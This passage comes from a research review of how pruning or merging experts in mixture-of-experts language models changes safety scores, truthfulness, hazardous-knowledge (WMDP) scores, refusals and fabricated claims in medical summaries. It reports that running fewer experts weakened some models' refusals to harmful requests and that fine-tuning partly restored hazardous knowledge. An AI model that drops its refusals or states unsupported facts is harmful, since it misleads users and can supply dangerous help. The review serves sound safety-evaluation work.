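| Random | 58.66 | 57.82 | 54.00 | 54.18 |
| HC-SMoE | 57.26 | 56.24 | 56.20 | 53.70 |
| Mosaic Pruning | 56.59 | 54.85 | not run | not run |
| REAP | 57.52 | 56.62 | 54.26 | 54.45 |
| MAESTRO | 57.97 | 56.14 | 53.95 | 53.81 |

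All the compressed models had been through recovery fine-tuning, which used LoRA to adjust the attention weights on 2,000 SlimOrca conversations. Their scores therefore reflect both the pruning and the fine-tuning.

Goel and colleagues call the safety scores broadly stable, but the score may be insensitive. Random deletion gave the best safety score on GPT-OSS-20B at both pruning levels, although at 50% it cut the model's average on science, medicine and similar subjects from 56.82 to 44.78. Stronger evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B with a quarter of its experts deleted by MAESTRO. Recovery fine-tuning raised its language understanding score from 47.85 to 73.92, but its safety score only from 57.28 to 57.97. A safety score that barely changes when a model is that badly damaged is little reason for reassurance. Part of the reason for the small change may be that a model choosing between two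 answers, as in Winogender, gets about half of them right by guessing.

Averaging can also hide changes in opposite directions. If a model scores 60, 40 and 70 on three tests before pruning and 66, 28 and 76 afterwards, the average is 56.7 both times, even though the second score has dropped by 12 points. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports a real case of this: compression can reduce the harmful text a model generates while worsening how it represents social groups, and it doesn't affect all groups equally.

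Even on a single test, individual answers can change while the overall score stays the same. Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, studied 50 models stored at reduced numerical precision. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Answers the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch. The study did not prune experts, but pruning could have the same effect, so the original and pruned models should be compared question by question.

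### Truthfulness fell and stayed down

In *Beyond Retraining-Free MoE Compression*, Hyeon and Do (2026) report each test separately. They compressed Qwen3-30B and Gemma-4-26B with two pruning and two merging methods, keeping 50%, 62.5% or 75% of the expert weights. They then fine-tuned all the remaining weights on 1,024 pieces of general web text. The table gives averages over the 12 compressed models, in per cent.

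| Test | Original | Compressed | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 85.3 | 76.1 | 72.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.1 | 36.5 | 36.1 |
| Recognising toxic statements | 81.2 | 70.8 | 69.3 |
| WMDP | 50.8 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

The fine-tuning restored more than half of the lost WMDP score but none of the lost truthfulness. It used so little general text that it can hardly have taught the models much about weapons, which suggests that compression had partly suppressed the hazardous knowledge. When Hyeon and Do retrained only the router, as in their earlier study, the WMDP score stayed at 43.7%, so better routing alone was evidently not enough to restore the knowledge.

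The result suggests that a pruned model may not be safer, because a user who repairs it with ordinary text may restore some hazardous knowledge without restoring its caution about false claims. However, the averages combine results from pruning and merging. Web text also gives a model little practice in rejecting misconceptions, so fine-tuning on suitable questions and answers might restore truthfulness too. Hyeon and Do recommend a separate safety evaluation after any such repair, and further safety training if necessary.

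### Refusals with fewer experts running

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) measured refusals directly while studying a common way to speed up MoE models, in which the provider keeps every expert in memory but runs fewer of them per token. The researchers gave nine models 472 harmful requests, both plainly and with added text that discouraged refusing. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful.

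The table gives the percentage of requests that produced a harmful response from each of the seven models in the main comparison when the prompt discouraged refusing. "Rescaled" means the gate weights of the selected experts always add up to the same total.

| Model | Gate weights | All selected experts run | About two thirds run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | not rescaled | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| OLMoE | not rescaled | 24.2 | 33.7 |
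| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | not rescaled | 43.6 | 50.2 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | rescaled | 41.7 | 42.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | rescaled | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | rescaled | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| Moonlight-16B | rescaled | 86.9 | 81.6 |

Refusals weakened significantly in the first three models, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. Qwen3-30B and Moonlight became safer. Human annotators confirmed the increase in harmful answers for Qwen1.5-MoE, but put it at 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful ones. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on plain requests, so a test using only those would have missed the problem.

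General damage to the model doesn't explain the result. A version of Qwen1.5-MoE stored at four bits per weight lost more accuracy than the version with fewer active experts, yet its rate of harmful responses was 8.5 points lower than the original model's.

In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 responses that turned from safe to harmful differed from the original response at the first token. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore ran all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. This brought the rate of harmful responses to within 1.3 points of the original in all three affected models and kept most of the gain in speed. On 889 new requests, the rate rose by 0.6 to 2.6 points with this remedy and by 5.8 to 21.4 points without it.

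The refusals were only suppressed, since they returned without any training once the experts ran again. Someone who has only a pruned file can't run those experts again. The figures may not apply to pruning, however. In the three affected models, running fewer experts also reduces the total gate weight, and this reduction alone increased harmful responses. After pruning, the router still selects the full number of experts, so the total may not fall in the same way.

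### Fluent summaries with wrong facts

A medical specialist that makes up a result can do harm without anyone asking it a dangerous question. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this by pruning four models with biomedical calibration data: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B, Nemotron 3 Nano and Qwen3.6-35B. They deleted experts in steps of 12.5% and compared six criteria for choosing them:

- random choice
- how often the router selects the expert
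- its total gate weight
- the total size of its outputs, regardless of gate weight
- EASY-EP
- REAP

Each run used 128 calibration examples, and the researchers repeated every setting with three different samples. They did no fine-tuning after pruning.

As a test of reliability, the models summarised clinical trials and wrote related-work sections from scientific abstracts. Three commercial language models then judged whether each text contained claims its sources did not support. Multiple-choice tests checked whether the tested models would accept a wrong suggested answer, answer a nonsensical medical question, or fail to choose "none of the above" when it was correct.

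Moderate pruning did little harm within biomedicine. The two Qwen models remained about as reliable as the originals after EASY-EP or REAP deleted half of their experts. GPT-OSS-20B, which has only 32 experts per layer, did worse. When EASY-EP deleted 50% of its experts instead of 37.5%, 17.3% of the model's related-work sections contained unsupported claims, up from 10.5%. The model still kept 96.9% of its original score on biomedical writing and extraction tasks. On ROUGE-L, which compares a text's word sequences with those of a reference text, it scored 0.102, slightly above the original model's 0.100.

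Overlap scores such as ROUGE-L can stay high despite a serious error, because a wrong fact may change only one word. In one summary, Qwen3-30B with a quarter of its experts deleted wrote "mg/ml" instead of "ng/ml", a millionfold difference in concentration. Two of the three models used as judges did not flag the error. In a check on 30 texts, human and automatic judgements of unsupported claims agreed well after moderate or heavy pruning. After light pruning they agreed hardly better than chance, so small increases in the error rate are uncertain.

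Very heavy pruning produced a misleading improvement. When the judges compared Qwen3.6's related-work sections with the original model's, it seemed to make fewer unsupported claims with 75% of its experts deleted than with 50% deleted. But its sections had shrunk to an average of 97 words, from 205 in the original model, which left less room for errors. When the judges assessed each section by itself, the share with unsupported claims had risen from 11.9% to 17.9%.

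Outside biomedicine, reliability fell sooner. With 37.5% of its experts deleted, GPT-OSS-20B made unsupported claims in 11.1% of its news summaries, up from 1.3%, while the overlap scores changed by less than 2%. Broader tests would have given a warning, since the model lost about a third of its general ability with only 12.5% of its experts deleted.

### Adding safety examples to the calibration data

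If refusals disappear because the calibration data contains nothing to refuse, an engineer can add requests that the model should refuse. In the earlier example, suppose the engineer adds 1,000 tokens of dangerous requests, and the router selects R for 300 of them. R's total contribution rises from 40 to 940, and its average rises from 0.2 to 940/500 = 1.88. Under REAP, R now ranks well above C, which still averages about 0.5. Under a rule based on totals, R still ranks far below C, whose total is 5,000. A small number of safety examples may therefore be enough to keep R under one pruning rule but not under another.

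The examples also need to cover the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer, since refusals in the SafeStart experiments depended mostly on these. Many short requests with their refusals would therefore probably help more than a few long ones.

In *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of safety data for Qwen3-30B and ERNIE-4.5-21B and found that fairness and safety after expert compression were highly sensitive to it. The merging method HC-SMoE was the least stable, while reducing numerical precision was generally more stable than compressing experts. This sensitivity doesn't mean that more safety data always helps.

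Yamaguchi and colleagues preserved much of Qwen3.6's general ability by adding general conversations to their biomedical calibration data. The table shows how this addition affected medical performance and reliability, in per cent, when they pruned the model with EASY-EP. Higher is better in the first row, and lower is better in the other two.

| Measure | 50% deleted, biomedical data | 50% deleted, mixed data | 75% deleted, biomedical data | 75% deleted, mixed data |
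|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical multiple-choice questions | 83.8 | 83.3 | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Related-work sections with unsupported claims | 12.1 | 8.8 | 17.9 | 35.8 |
| News summaries with unsupported claims | 3.1 | 6.0 | 21.1 | 32.3 |

With 50% of experts pruned, the mixed data barely reduced medical performance. At 75%, it still improved general ability, but it lowered medical accuracy and made unsupported claims more common, even in news summaries. These results varied a lot between calibration samples. With so few experts left, keeping one for general use means deleting another that medicine needs, and experts kept for safety examples would take up the same limited places.

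Safety examples could also undermine an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge. A request about pathogens that the model should refuse may activate experts that hold facts about pathogens as well as experts that help the model refuse, and the usual scores don't distinguish between the two. An engineer trying to preserve refusals might therefore keep the knowledge too. Using requests about other dangerous subjects might avoid this, provided that the model uses the same experts to refuse them.
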